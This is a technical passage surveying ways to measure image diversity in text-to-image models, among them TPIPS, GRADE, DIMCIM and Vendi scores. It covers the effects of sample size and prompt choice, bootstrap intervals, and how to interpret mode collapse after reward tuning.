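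The table compares three methods on two generators, using four images per set and the same rescaling for all three embeddings. CADS is an earlier method that adds noise to the prompt's embedding during generation and takes no instruction about what to vary.

| Generator and method | TPIPS for the requested attribute | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ordinary seeds | 0.211 | 0.338 | 0.364 |
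| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CADS | 0.298 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, T-DIG | 0.359 | 0.505 | 0.488 |
| Qwen-Image, ordinary seeds | 0.124 | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| Qwen-Image, CADS | 0.293 | 0.502 | 0.540 |
| Qwen-Image, T-DIG | 0.379 | 0.542 | 0.452 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CADS scores higher than T-DIG with both general embeddings but lower for the requested attribute. *T-DIG* concludes that very little of the variety from CADS lies in the requested attribute. The table alone doesn't support so strong a claim, because CADS raised the TPIPS score by 41% on this generator and more than doubled it on Qwen-Image. The comparison also favours T-DIG because its training rewarded a high TPIPS score.

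The human ratings are more convincing. Raters who knew the requested attribute scored each set from 1 to 10 for how much it varied in that respect. Across four generators, T-DIG's average scores ranged from 7.4 to 8.3, those of CADS from 3.9 to 5.1, and those of ordinary seeds from 2.4 to 3.9. Two sets can therefore be about equally diverse by DINOv2 or DreamSim and still look very different to someone who cares about one attribute. (T-DIG's gains are not gains in within-prompt diversity, since each of its images has its own prompt.)

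The T-DIG sets that people rated highly had TPIPS scores of only about 0.36 to 0.37. Because the general level of TPIPS similarities is undetermined, a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that a set has 37% of the possible variety.

A high score can also come from images that don't match the prompt. When TPIPS diversity was the only reward in T-DIG's training, the score rose from 0.333 to 0.617 on one generator, but an automatic measure of how well the images matched the original prompt fell from 0.865 to 0.228. The full system avoids this by penalising images that match the prompt less well or that people would like less.

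### GRADE and DIMCIM, which read attribute values

TPIPS returns a similarity score, which doesn't show what the images have in common. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a vision-language model to identify the named attribute's value in each image.

1. A language model lists attributes of a concept, such as the shape of a cookie, along with a question about each attribute and its possible values.
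2. The generator makes 100 images from a prompt that leaves these attributes open.
3. GPT-4o answers the question for each image with a value from the list. Images that fit none of the values are dropped.
4. The score is the entropy of the values' shares, divided by the highest entropy possible.

If pᵥ is the share of images with value v and the list has m values, the score is

G = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ / log m.

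G is 0 if every image has the same value and 1 if all m values are equally common. If 100 images of dancers show 70 leaping, 20 bowing and 10 crouching, and the list also includes a turn, which never appears, then G = 0.58. With four more unused poses on the list, the same images would score 0.39, so scores are comparable only when the lists are the same.

If the kernel is 1 for two images with the same value and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score (VS) is the exponential of the entropy in GRADE's formula, so G = log(VS)/log m. For the 100 dancers, this Vendi score is 2.23 however many unused poses the list contains.

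Rassin and colleagues tested twelve models on 100 common concepts. Their single-prompt scores, which measure within-prompt diversity, averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.32 for FLUX.1 dev to 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1. When they pooled the images from six prompts per concept, the average was 0.57. In 49% to 70% of single-prompt cases, depending on the model, at least 80% of the images shared the same attribute value. The scores for individual attributes are easy to interpret. For "a rug at a palace", every rug from FLUX.1 dev was patterned, so the score was 0. For "a car in a car dealership", the same model scored 0.78 on the colour of the car.

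Rassin and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the majority answer of three people, and the two matched for 90.2% of 1,000 images. This shows that GPT-4o can read attributes, but the comparison didn't test whether people would find a set with a higher score more diverse. Reading errors can also hide collapse. If a model drew only round cakes and GPT-4o misread one in ten as square, the score over those two shapes would be 0.47 instead of 0.

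*DIMCIM* uses probabilities instead of single answers. For each image and each value, a vision-language model estimates the probability that the image shows, for example, "a wooden table". The balance of a value a is

S(a) = (average probability of a) − (average probability of the other values).

The Does-It Metric is 1 minus the average absolute value of S(a). It is 1 if the model produces all values equally often, but complete collapse doesn't always reduce it to 0. If every image clearly shows the same one of m values, S is 1 for that value and −1/(m − 1) for each of the others, so the metric is 1 − 2/m, which is 0 for two values and 0.8 for ten. The benchmark averages about 3.4 values per attribute, so complete collapse would score roughly 0.41. The four models tested scored between 0.785 and 0.815, and the differences between them look smaller than they would on a scale that started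 at 0.

Uninformative probabilities from the vision-language model can also produce a perfect score. If it gave every value a probability of 0.5 for every image, each S would be 0 and the metric would be 1. The same would happen if the generator never drew a table and every probability was 0.

A second measure, the Can-It Metric, adds the attribute value to the prompt and checks whether it appears in the image. This helps to separate what a model cannot draw from what it seldom draws, as with the refrigerators whose colours varied only when the prompt specified them. But failure on request doesn't prove that a model can no longer produce a kind of picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large struggled to draw birds with closed wings when the prompt specified them, yet it drew them in response to prompts that didn't.

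A vision-language model can also compare two whole sets. Albuquerque and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash both sets of eight images, named the attribute and told it to count its values. The model matched the intended answers on the control sets more often than the human raters did. It can also report a tie, and the embeddings handled ties badly.

### A general score or a named attribute

Critics object to general scores for several reasons. Rassin and colleagues object that the Vendi score depends on the similarity function and cannot be explained in ordinary language. *DIMCIM* adds that similarity between pairs of images may not reflect the variety that matters in the real world. People also want different kinds of variety from the same prompt. For a picture of people at a table with laptops and books, one participant in the T-DIG study wanted different laptops and camera angles, another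 wanted different activities, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. A general score cannot show which of these requests a set of images satisfies.

People's judgments of overall similarity are still not arbitrary. When Wang and colleagues asked which of three images looked most different overall, raters agreed with DreamSim 65.1% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. The W1KP scale also matched human ratings of overall similarity almost as well as a single rater did.

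General scores also cover attributes that nobody thought to list. If a tuned model started putting the same red curtain behind every dancer, a list of pose, costume and lighting would miss the change, but LPIPS would probably fall. Rassin and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE leaves unlisted attributes unassessed. Having a model write the list doesn't solve this, because the model can systematically omit attributes it fails to perceive, as Wang and colleagues warn of their own data. A long list also lets a team make a collapsed model look diverse by reporting only the attributes whose diversity held steady. Choosing the attributes before tuning would prevent this.

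A general diversity score is good evidence that a model keeps producing nearly the same picture, and it doesn't require a list of attributes to check. The Vendi score agreed with raters on a named attribute only about 65% of the time, so a general score is weak evidence about colour or pose alone. A team that wants to claim its model still produces varied poses needs to measure pose directly.

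## How sample size and prompt choice change the score

General diversity scores and scores for a named attribute both depend on how many images a team generates and which prompts it uses. Changing the sample size or the prompts can make the same model look more or less diverse.

### The number of images

Suppose every pair of images from a prompt has cosine similarity 0.8. For n images, the Vendi score's matrix K/n has one eigenvalue of 0.8 + 0.2/n and n − 1 eigenvalues of 0.2/n.

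| Images | Largest eigenvalue | Each other eigenvalue | Vendi score | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.805 | 0.005 | 3.35 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.8005 | 0.0005 | 5.44 | 0.2 |

The images are equally similar in every row. The Vendi score still rises because each new image adds a direction, so the part of the total outside the main direction spreads over more eigenvalues.

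The mean pairwise distance has no such trend. Let μ be the expected distance between two images from random seeds. Every pair has expected distance μ, so the average over pairs does too, however many pairs there are. More images only make the average less noisy. (IntDiv, which divides by n², does depend on n. With μ = 0.2, its expected value is 0.15 for four images and 0.195 for 40.)

Published Vendi scores are therefore hard to compare. Harrington and colleagues measured 2.00 for SDXL-Turbo with four images per prompt. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.60 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 20 images from each one-word prompt. Both teams used DINOv2, but the ratio of their scores overstates the difference in diversity between the models. If all pairs of images are equally similar, a score of 2.00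 from four images corresponds to about 3.5 from 20.

Small sets of images can also greatly understate a loss of diversity. Suppose a base model draws from ten unrelated templates with equal probability, and a tuned model draws from only five. With a very large number of images, the Vendi score would fall from 10 to 5. With four images, the expected score falls only from 3.36 to 2.82, or 16%, because four images can't show more than four templates.

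### When the score settles, and the truncated version

Ospanov and Farnia studied how many images it takes for the Vendi score to stop rising. With the cosine kernel and an embedding of d numbers, at most d eigenvalues can be above zero, so the score can't exceed d. They used DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet photographs, for which d is 768, and the cosine-kernel score had almost stopped rising at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, which has no such limit, the score was still rising at 20,000. Much larger sets are impractical because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of images.

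They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the cosine-kernel score differs from its limit by at most

√(8d log(2/δ)/n) · log(nd / (32 log(2/δ))),

provided n is large enough. For d = 768, n = 20,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12.5. The logarithm of the score can never exceed log 768, or 6.6, so the bound has no practical use at this size. The evidence that 5,000 images are enough comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

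Ospanov and Farnia propose the truncated Vendi score for kernels whose scores settle slowly as the sample grows. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, adds the same amount to each so that they sum to 1, and computes the score from the results. In the example with similarity 0.8 and 40 images, the four largest eigenvalues are 0.805, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.005. They sum to 0.82, so with t = 4 each gains 0.18/4 = 0.045. The new values are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the same as for four images, so the score is again 1.80.

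Ospanov and Farnia used t = 10,000, and the truncated score settled shortly after 10,000 images. That setting doesn't change a within-prompt score computed from 20 images, because the set has only 20 eigenvalues and truncation removes none of them. A small t does change the score, but it can hide collapse. In large sets from the ten-template and five-template models, truncation at t = 4 leaves four equal eigenvalues, so both models score 4.

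The order-2 Vendi score needs far fewer images to get close to its limit. In the example above, it is 1.37 for four images and 1.54 for 40, and its limit is 1.56. Ospanov and Farnia prove that it converges for every kernel, at a rate that does not depend on d.

The simplest solution is to generate the same number of images with both models. If one set has 40 images and the other has 4, a team can score many random subsets of 4 from the larger set and average the results. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare species counts from samples of different sizes.

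### Rare kinds of picture

Suppose a base model shows the dancer from behind in 5% of its images. The probability that n images include no such view is 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for four images, 60% for ten and 36% for 20. A team would need 59 images to have a 95% chance of getting at least one back view.

A tuned model may still produce views from behind even if a set of 20 of its images includes none. Even a view that appears in 14% of the model's images would be missing from about one in 20 such sets. A low-order Vendi score doesn't help, because it can only give more weight to rare images that are already in the set.

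Using many prompts helps if the same loss affects all of them. With 100 prompts and 20 images each, the base model should show a dancer from behind at least once on about 64 prompts. If the tuned model never does, the loss is clear overall, although no single prompt could establish it.

### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

Twenty images form 190 pairs but come from only 20 random draws. If 19 of the images are 0.2 apart from each other and the last, a blurred one, is 0.6 from all of them, the mean distance is 0.24. If the blurred image's seed had produced an image 0.2 from the others, 19 distances would have changed and the mean would have been 0.20.

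Let s be the standard deviation of a single distance and ρ the correlation between two distances that share an image. The variance of the mean pairwise distance is then

Var(D) = 2s² / (n(n − 1)) · [1 + 2(n − 2)ρ].

Each pair shares an image with 2(n − 2) other pairs, which is 36 when n = 20. If s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.025. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.007 and make a confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

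### An interval for the difference between two models

A team usually wants to know how much tuning changed diversity on a certain kind of prompt, but it tests only a sample of those prompts. It can estimate the resulting uncertainty by resampling the tested prompts, a method known as the bootstrap.

1. For each prompt, compute the score for both models from the same number of images, and subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's.
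2. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original list. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Working with each prompt's difference in score matters because some prompts allow much more variety than others. Suppose the average score over 100 prompts falls from 0.40 for one model to 0.34 for another. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, but the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval for the fall is about 0.05 to 0.07. Treating the two lists of scores as unrelated would give about 0.03 to 0.09.

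This interval already covers the randomness of the seeds, because the choice of seeds changes each prompt's difference and so adds to the spread between prompts. Resampling the seeds as well would count that randomness twice. When the claim is about one prompt or a fixed list of prompts, the team does need to resample seeds. It keeps every prompt and draws seeds with replacement within each, using the same draws for both models if they shared seeds.

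Drawing seeds with replacement pairs some images with themselves, at distance 0. On average, this multiplies the mean distance by (n − 1)/n, a 25% reduction for four images. Leaving out those pairs corrects the mean distance. The Vendi score has no equally simple correction, so it is safer to generate several separate batches for each prompt and see how much their scores vary.

Adding prompts often reduces the standard error more than adding images per prompt. Suppose the true differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.04, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, giving a combined standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.0050. Doubling the images per prompt lowers it to about 0.0045, while doubling the prompts lowers it to 0.0035.

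Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 prompts for each level of detail, so their 95% intervals are narrow, such as 5.60 ± 0.05. With 100 similar prompts, the interval would be about ± 0.37, too wide to detect many of the smaller differences they report.

### Detailed prompts leave less room

Zhang and colleagues tested how detail in the prompt affects diversity. They had a vision-language model describe photographs at four levels of detail, with median lengths of one, two, five and eight words, and generated 20 images per description. The average Vendi score fell from 9.23 for the shortest descriptions to 6.48 for the longest with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 5.60 to 3.97 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

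Some of this fall is legitimate, because fewer pictures fit a longer description. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues also scored real photographs that a separate network had matched to each description. The table shows their results for one series of prompts.

| Prompt | Real photographs | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 15.87 | 8.72 |
| Grand building | 15.49 | 6.07 |
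| Grand building, ornate domes | 14.04 | 4.90 |
| Golden domes and buildings against a clear sky | 8.47 | 4.37 |

From the first prompt to the third, the diversity score falls by 12% for real photographs and by 44% for the model's images, so the added detail explains only part of the model's loss. On the fourth prompt, which is much more restrictive, the photographs lose far more variety than the model's images do. The photographs are an imperfect standard because they match long descriptions less well than short ones, so they may vary more than the descriptions allow.

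People also tended to see less diversity in images from more detailed prompts. Nine annotators made 900 comparisons between sets of 16 images from prompts with different levels of detail. They judged the set from the least detailed prompts more diverse than the set from the most detailed ones 79% of the time. Between the two most detailed levels, they chose the set from the less detailed prompts 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with roughly 150 comparisons.

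In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues lengthened prompts to as many as 100 words. For most models, diversity stopped falling at about 30 words, while the images matched the prompts less and less well. The researchers suggest that the models could not follow all the added instructions. A steady score on very long prompts may therefore mean that the model fails to follow some details, rather than that the prompts still allow varied images.

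Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, tested prompts of 250 to 450 words. With six seeds per prompt, the Vendi score was highest for the first sentence alone, lower for the first three sentences, and lowest for the full prompt. Part of this drop is mode collapse, because images from long prompts also became more alike in details the prompts had not specified, such as hairstyle and background composition.

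Adding informative detail to a prompt does not always reduce variety, although Ruan and colleagues argue from entropy that it must. If a model draws the same robin nine times out of ten for "a bird", then "a tropical bird" could well produce more variety. Zhang and colleagues give a reason why short prompts can reduce variety. They trained a small model on points in four clusters labelled as white or black cats and dogs, then gave it the unfamiliar prompt "cat". With strong guidance, most of the points fell between the two cat clusters, and the Vendi score was 1.03 instead of 1.82. Current image models learn largely from long, machine-written captions, so one-word prompts may be similarly unfamiliar to them.

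Open-ended prompts are best for detecting collapse. If the base model scores only 1.2 on a very detailed prompt, a tuned model has almost no room to score lower.

### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose a base model has a Vendi score of 5 on each of 100 prompts. After tuning, it scores 5.2 on 90 of them and 1 on the other ten, where every seed gives the same picture. The average falls by about 4%, from 5 to 4.78. A small loss on every prompt would give the same average, but it would be a much smaller problem for a user who needs one of those ten prompts.

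A plot of the tuned model's score against the base model's, with one point per prompt, would reveal the ten prompts at once. So would the share of prompts below a stated score, and Rassin and colleagues report a similar share alongside their average. With few images per prompt, some of the lowest scores will be due to unlucky seeds, so a team should generate new images for its lowest-scoring prompts before calling them collapsed.

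The type of average also matters, because the geometric mean gives more weight to a collapsed prompt than the ordinary mean does. The geometric mean of the tuned model's scores is exp(0.9 · log 5.2 + 0.1 · log 1) = 4.41, a fall of 12%.

### Conditional Vendi

A single Vendi score for images pooled from many prompts mixes the variety that comes from the prompts with the variety that the model adds. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate the two using a similarity matrix for the images, K_X, and another for their prompts, K_T. With H as the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues,

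Conditional Vendi = exp[H((K_X ⊙ K_T)/n) − H(K_T/n)].

The Conditional Vendi score multiplies the image and prompt similarity matrices entry by entry, so two images count as similar only if their prompts are similar too. Subtracting the entropy of the prompts then removes the variety that comes from the prompts. The ordinary Vendi score of the pooled images equals the Conditional Vendi score times Information Vendi, which measures how closely the images depend on the prompts.

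Suppose a model generates two images for each of two unrelated prompts, a dancer and a lighthouse. If the two images for each prompt are identical, the pooled Vendi score is 2 and the Conditional Vendi score is 2/2 = 1. If all four images are unrelated, the pooled score is 4 and the conditional score is 4/2 = 2. The conditional score is thus the number of distinct images per prompt.

When the prompts are unrelated and each has the same number of images, Conditional Vendi equals the geometric mean of the Vendi scores computed separately for each prompt. Jalali and colleagues prove an approximate version for groups of similar prompts, in which larger groups get more weight.

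One test of the Conditional Vendi score used pictures of animals generated by SDXL from prompts such as "An animal is resting under a tree" and "A cow is resting under a tree". As the number of species grew, the ordinary Vendi score rose for both kinds of prompt. Conditional Vendi rose clearly only when the prompts did not name the animal and the model supplied the variety itself.

Unlike scoring each prompt separately, Conditional Vendi doesn't need several images per prompt. It can use a collection with one image for each of thousands of prompts, as long as many of the prompts are similar. But comparing images across similar prompts makes it a weaker test of within-prompt collapse. Suppose a model gives a different picture for each of ten rewordings of the dancer prompt, but each wording gives the same picture for every seed. If K_T treats the rewordings as identical, Conditional Vendi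 can be as high as 10, even though each wording would get 1 if scored separately.

The result also depends on the bandwidth of the prompt kernel. If it is so narrow that every prompt is unrelated to the rest, and each has one image, the score is 1 whatever the images look like. If it is so wide that all prompts count as the same, the score equals the ordinary pooled Vendi score. (Jalali and colleagues write that a very wide setting gives the average of the per-prompt scores, but this contradicts their formula.)

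Conditional Vendi also needs very large samples. Multiplying the two kernels multiplies their dimensions, so two 512-dimensional embeddings give 262,144 dimensions. In tests on captioned photographs, the score had not settled at 25,000 prompt-image pairs. A truncated version with t = 10,000 and an order-2 version both settled before 15,000 pairs.

A team that can generate its own images can better test for within-prompt collapse by scoring each prompt separately. This method needs no text kernel, works with small image sets if the set size is fixed, and shows which prompts have collapsed.

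### What to report

For others to reproduce a diversity score, a paper has to state:

- the full list of prompts and how the team chose them;
- the number of images per prompt, the seeds, whether both models used the same ones, and the rule for discarding any images;
- the exact version of each model, the sampler, the number of steps, the guidance strength and the resolution;
- the network behind the score, including its version, the layer or token used, and how the images were resized;
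- the distance formula or kernel, with any scaling of the embeddings, and for a Vendi score the order, bandwidth and truncation;
- how the team averaged over prompts, how the scores were spread, and what it resampled to get the interval.

Guidance strength is especially important because its effect can change direction. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger guidance generally lowered the Vendi score, but the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose again at their highest setting. They suspect that oversaturated colours affected the DINOv2 embeddings. Publishing the images with the scores would let readers see such problems and compute other scores from the same images.

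## What the scores show about reward-tuned models

When a model's within-prompt diversity score falls after reward tuning, the conclusion that the model has collapsed depends on four premises.

1. Both models generated their images with the same sampling settings.
2. The fall is larger than chance alone would produce.
3. The embedding responds to the kind of variety that the team believes the model has lost.
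4. That variety was wanted, and did not come from malformed or off-prompt images.

### Testing the premises

Sampling settings can change a score even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues measured untuned models with and without CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding during generation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CADS raised the DreamSim score from 0.647 to 0.687. If a team used CADS for the base model's images but not for the tuned model's, the tuned model would score about 6% lower even if tuning had changed nothing.

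This kind of mismatch is easy to introduce by accident, because training and evaluation often use different samplers. Liu, Li and colleagues generated this model's training images in 16 steps, 14 of which added fresh noise, but evaluated it with 40 steps that added none. A diversity score logged during such training is not comparable with the base model's score from an evaluation.

A method's score can vary by chance from one training run to the next, as well as with the choice of prompts and seeds. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned models to raise the LAION aesthetic score, an automatic rating of how attractive an image looks. They ran each method three times. SEIKO-UCB's DreamSim score averaged 0.32 across the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A close variant, SEIKO-Bootstrap, averaged 0.24,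 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

If a team switched from the first method to the second and saw the score fall from 0.32 to 0.24, the drop would be weak evidence that the new method caused it. The gap of 0.08 is only half its standard error, so another set of runs could easily reverse it. A confidence interval computed by resampling prompts or seeds misses the variation between training runs because it describes a single trained model. A claim about the training method therefore needs several runs, although one is enough for a claim about that model.

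A score can also fall for a reason other than the one the team assumes. Suppose the average DreamSim distance between pictures of a dancer is 0.40, of which palette and lighting contribute 0.25, the dancer's appearance 0.10 and the pose 0.05. If tuning gives every picture the same golden palette and lighting, the distance falls to 0.15. The model has lost variety, but a team that reported a collapse of pose would be wrong. Similarly, the character-drawing method CoDi greatly lowered the DreamSim distance but barely changed pose diversity.

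Finally, the lost variety may have come from mistakes. Suppose eight of a base model's ten dancers are well drawn and 0.4 apart, while the other two have extra limbs and are 0.8 from every other picture. The mean distance is 0.55. If tuning corrects the two faulty dancers, so that all ten are 0.4 apart, the mean falls by 27% without any loss of useful variety. To check this, a team could remove faulty and off-prompt images from both sets by the same rule, then score equal numbers of the remaining images.

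In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered the DreamSim score from 0.75 to 0.58 but raised the ImageReward score from 0.93 to 1.14. ImageReward is an automatic rating of how well images match their prompts and appeal to people. Some of the lost variety may therefore have consisted of poor or off-prompt images, but the averages do not show how much.

Reward tuning can lower a model's diversity score even when it works as intended, and whether the result is desirable is a matter of judgment. Suppose the base model draws photographs and woodcuts equally often, and photographs earn 2 more points of reward. Under the exponential target that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe, the ideal tuned model draws photographs 88% of the time. If images of the same kind have similarity 1 and images of different kinds have similarity 0, the Vendi score falls from 2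 to 1.44.

That fall follows from the target, so it does not mean the training went wrong. It may still be worse for someone who wanted a woodcut. The reward reflects an average preference, and the diversity score cannot show whether that preference is a good reason to make woodcuts rare.

### When a score stays high

A steady score also does not prove that a model has kept its variety. Suppose the base model's ten pictures of a dancer are all 0.4 apart in cosine distance. After tuning, five pictures show nearly the same dancer and are only 0.05 apart, while the other five ignore the prompt and are 0.7 from every other picture. The mean cosine distance rises from 0.40 to 0.56 and the Vendi score hardly changes, from 4.2 to 4.3, even though the model has collapsed on the pictures that follow the prompt.

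Kang and colleagues report a case in which LPIPS alone would be misleading. They tuned one model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a penalty for deviating from the base model. Its LPIPS score was 0.47, and two versions of their own method, SQDF, scored 0.49 and 0.51, so the three appear similarly varied. But the PPO model's ImageReward was −1.35, against 1.14 and 1.10 for the SQDF models, which suggests that many of its images no longer matched their prompts. DreamSim separated the PPO model from the SQDF models more clearly, with scores of 0.44 against 0.53 and 0.54.

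A model that ignores the prompt can still score low on diversity. Kang and colleagues show images from successive stages of training with DRaFT, a method that updates the model using the gradient of the reward. As the aesthetic score rose, the requested subjects gave way to abstract textures, and the backgrounds and textures became more alike. LPIPS and DreamSim fell along with the prompt-matching scores. A team therefore needs to measure prompt matching separately, because the diversity score could rise or fall when the model stops following the prompt.

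### How far tuned models fall below their base models

Liu, Li and colleagues tuned models on two rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, which predict which of two images people would prefer. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same seeds for every model. For each prompt, they averaged the squared distances between the images' DreamSim embeddings and, separately, between their CLIP embeddings. Kang and colleagues generated 32 images per prompt and measured LPIPS and the cosine distance between DreamSim features.

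The first four rows of the table come from *Beyond the Dirac Delta* and use GRPO, which generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the base model. The last three rows come from the study by Kang and colleagues, whose SQDF method includes such a penalty.

| Base model | Reward | Method | Fall in DreamSim score | Fall in second score |
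|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | GRPO | 49% | 59% (CLIP) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2 | GRPO | 43% | 59% (CLIP) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | GRPO | 42% | 54% (CLIP) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2 | GRPO | 40% | 33% (CLIP) |
| SDXL | Aesthetic score | DRaFT | 33% | 17% (LPIPS) |
| SDXL | Aesthetic score | SQDF | 21% | 14% (LPIPS) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | SQDF | 23% | 14% (LPIPS) |

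There is strong evidence that the GRPO models collapsed. They were run with the same seeds as the base models, and even the smallest drop in the DreamSim score, 0.26, is more than 20 times the reported standard deviations of about 0.01. The CLIP score also fell sharply, although the two scores are not independent, since DreamSim includes CLIP. According to Liu, Li and colleagues, the tuned models repeated the same breeds, poses and backgrounds, which a prompt such as "Rat" leaves open. The scores do not show how much of the base models' variety came from bad images, but correcting mistakes would not fully explain the repetition in the examples.

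Kang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they say only that they computed distances "across all generated images". With 45 animal prompts and 32 images each, only about 2% of all image pairs share a prompt. If the average includes all pairs, the drops in average distance mainly show that images of different animals became more alike.

The size of the scores is a reason to suspect this. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kang and colleagues report a cosine distance of 0.75. With the same guidance strength and similar prompts, Liu, Li and colleagues report a squared Euclidean distance of 0.748, which equals a cosine distance of about 0.37 if the embeddings have length 1. Including pairs of different animals, or some other difference in the calculation, could explain the higher figure. Kang and colleagues also show sets of images for single prompts, such as "Bee" and "Turtle", in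 which most of the other methods' pictures look alike. Some within-prompt collapse is therefore likely, but the scores may not measure its size.

### Comparing models at equal reward

Higher reward often comes with lower diversity, so a fair comparison holds reward fixed. This is difficult because the base model's average reward is normally lower than the tuned model's. A team could generate many images with the base model and keep a high-scoring subset whose average reward matches the tuned model's. If that subset were more diverse than the tuned model's images, tuning would have reduced diversity more than that reward required. But after a large gain in reward, the base model may produce too few images that score highly enough.

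Comparing tuned models with one another is easier. Kang and colleagues plotted diversity against reward at six points during each training run, so readers can compare methods at any reward both reached. Liu, Huang and colleagues compared their method, DiverseGRPO, with the standard Flow-GRPO method at nearly equal quality. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO had a PickScore rating of 0.884 and a DreamSim diversity score of 0.152, compared with 0.881 and 0.128 for Flow-GRPO. Its diversity score was therefore 19% higher. The lead was 14% both on FLUX.1 dev and when they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a different reward, HPSv3.

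Liu, Huang and colleagues do not report a score for the untuned model, so their results do not show how much of the loss of diversity DiverseGRPO prevented. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues tested DiverseGRPO in their own setup, which allows an estimate. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, the DreamSim score was 0.647 for the base model, 0.376 after GRPO and 0.440 after DiverseGRPO. DiverseGRPO scored 17% higher than GRPO, close to the gain Liu, Huang and colleagues reported, but it prevented less than a quarter of the loss and still scored 32% below the base model.

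Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, compared PPO with their own method, LOOP. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on the aesthetic score and measured the average CLIP cosine distance within a batch of images for each of four prompts: hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah. PPO gave the lowest diversity on all four. The version of LOOP that generated four images per prompt at each training step had higher reward and higher diversity than PPO. On the main aesthetic test, it averaged 7.71 against PPO's 6.68.

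LOOP did better than PPO on both reward and diversity, so a trade-off between the two cannot explain PPO's low diversity. Gupta and colleagues conclude that PPO caused mode collapse, but their plot omits the base model. It therefore shows that PPO's images varied less than LOOP's, but not how much variety either method removed. The plot also uses only one embedding and four prompts, and they did not check that the plotted images matched the prompts.

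Small differences in diversity scores are especially easy to misread when rewards also differ. Kang and colleagues credit a replay buffer, a store of earlier images reused in training, with preserving diversity. The DreamSim score was 0.58 with the buffer and 0.56 without it, but the model without the buffer had a higher aesthetic score, 8.06 against 7.87. That higher reward may account for some or all of the difference in diversity.

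### When scores disagree

Liu, Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with six methods. When PickScore was the reward, DreamSim, CLIP and the Vendi score all ranked the six tuned models in the same order. When HPSv2 was the reward, their rankings differed. In the table, the "KL penalty" penalizes differences from the base model, and the last four methods include a way to preserve diversity.

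| Tuning method | Reward | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.647 | 0.212 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.772 | 0.387 | 0.142 | 33.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.791 | 0.403 | 0.141 | 35.7 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.730 | 0.401 | 0.149 | 34.6 |
| GARDO | 0.822 | 0.410 | 0.146 | 31.7 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.825 | 0.407 | 0.148 | 31.5 |
| DRIFT | 0.900 | 0.446 | 0.159 | 39.0 |

The base model ranks far ahead on all three scores, and DRIFT, the method that Liu, Li and colleagues developed, ranks second. The order of the other models depends on the score. GARDO and DiverseGRPO come next by DreamSim but last by Vendi.

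Forty images of one prompt cannot have a Vendi score above 40, so a score of 72.7 must come from images of several prompts pooled together. The Vendi score therefore probably measures something broader than within-prompt diversity. If a model varied its images of each prompt slightly more but made images of different prompts look more alike, the DreamSim score would rise and a pooled Vendi score could fall. The two scores could also disagree because of the embedding used for the Vendi score, which the paper does not name.

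The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. When Liu, Li and colleagues used 200 prompts, GARDO and DiverseGRPO had slightly higher Vendi scores than plain GRPO (33.3 and 33.7 against 31.7). The disagreement on 40 prompts is therefore weak evidence that these methods lost any particular attribute.

The two GRPO models had nearly equal DreamSim scores (0.376 for the PickScore model and 0.387 for the HPSv2 model) but different CLIP scores (0.097 and 0.142). With 200 prompts, the HPSv2 model was still more diverse by CLIP (0.120 against 0.102) but slightly less diverse by DreamSim (0.348 against 0.361). Both scores were computed from the same pairs with the same formula, so the disagreement must come from the embeddings.

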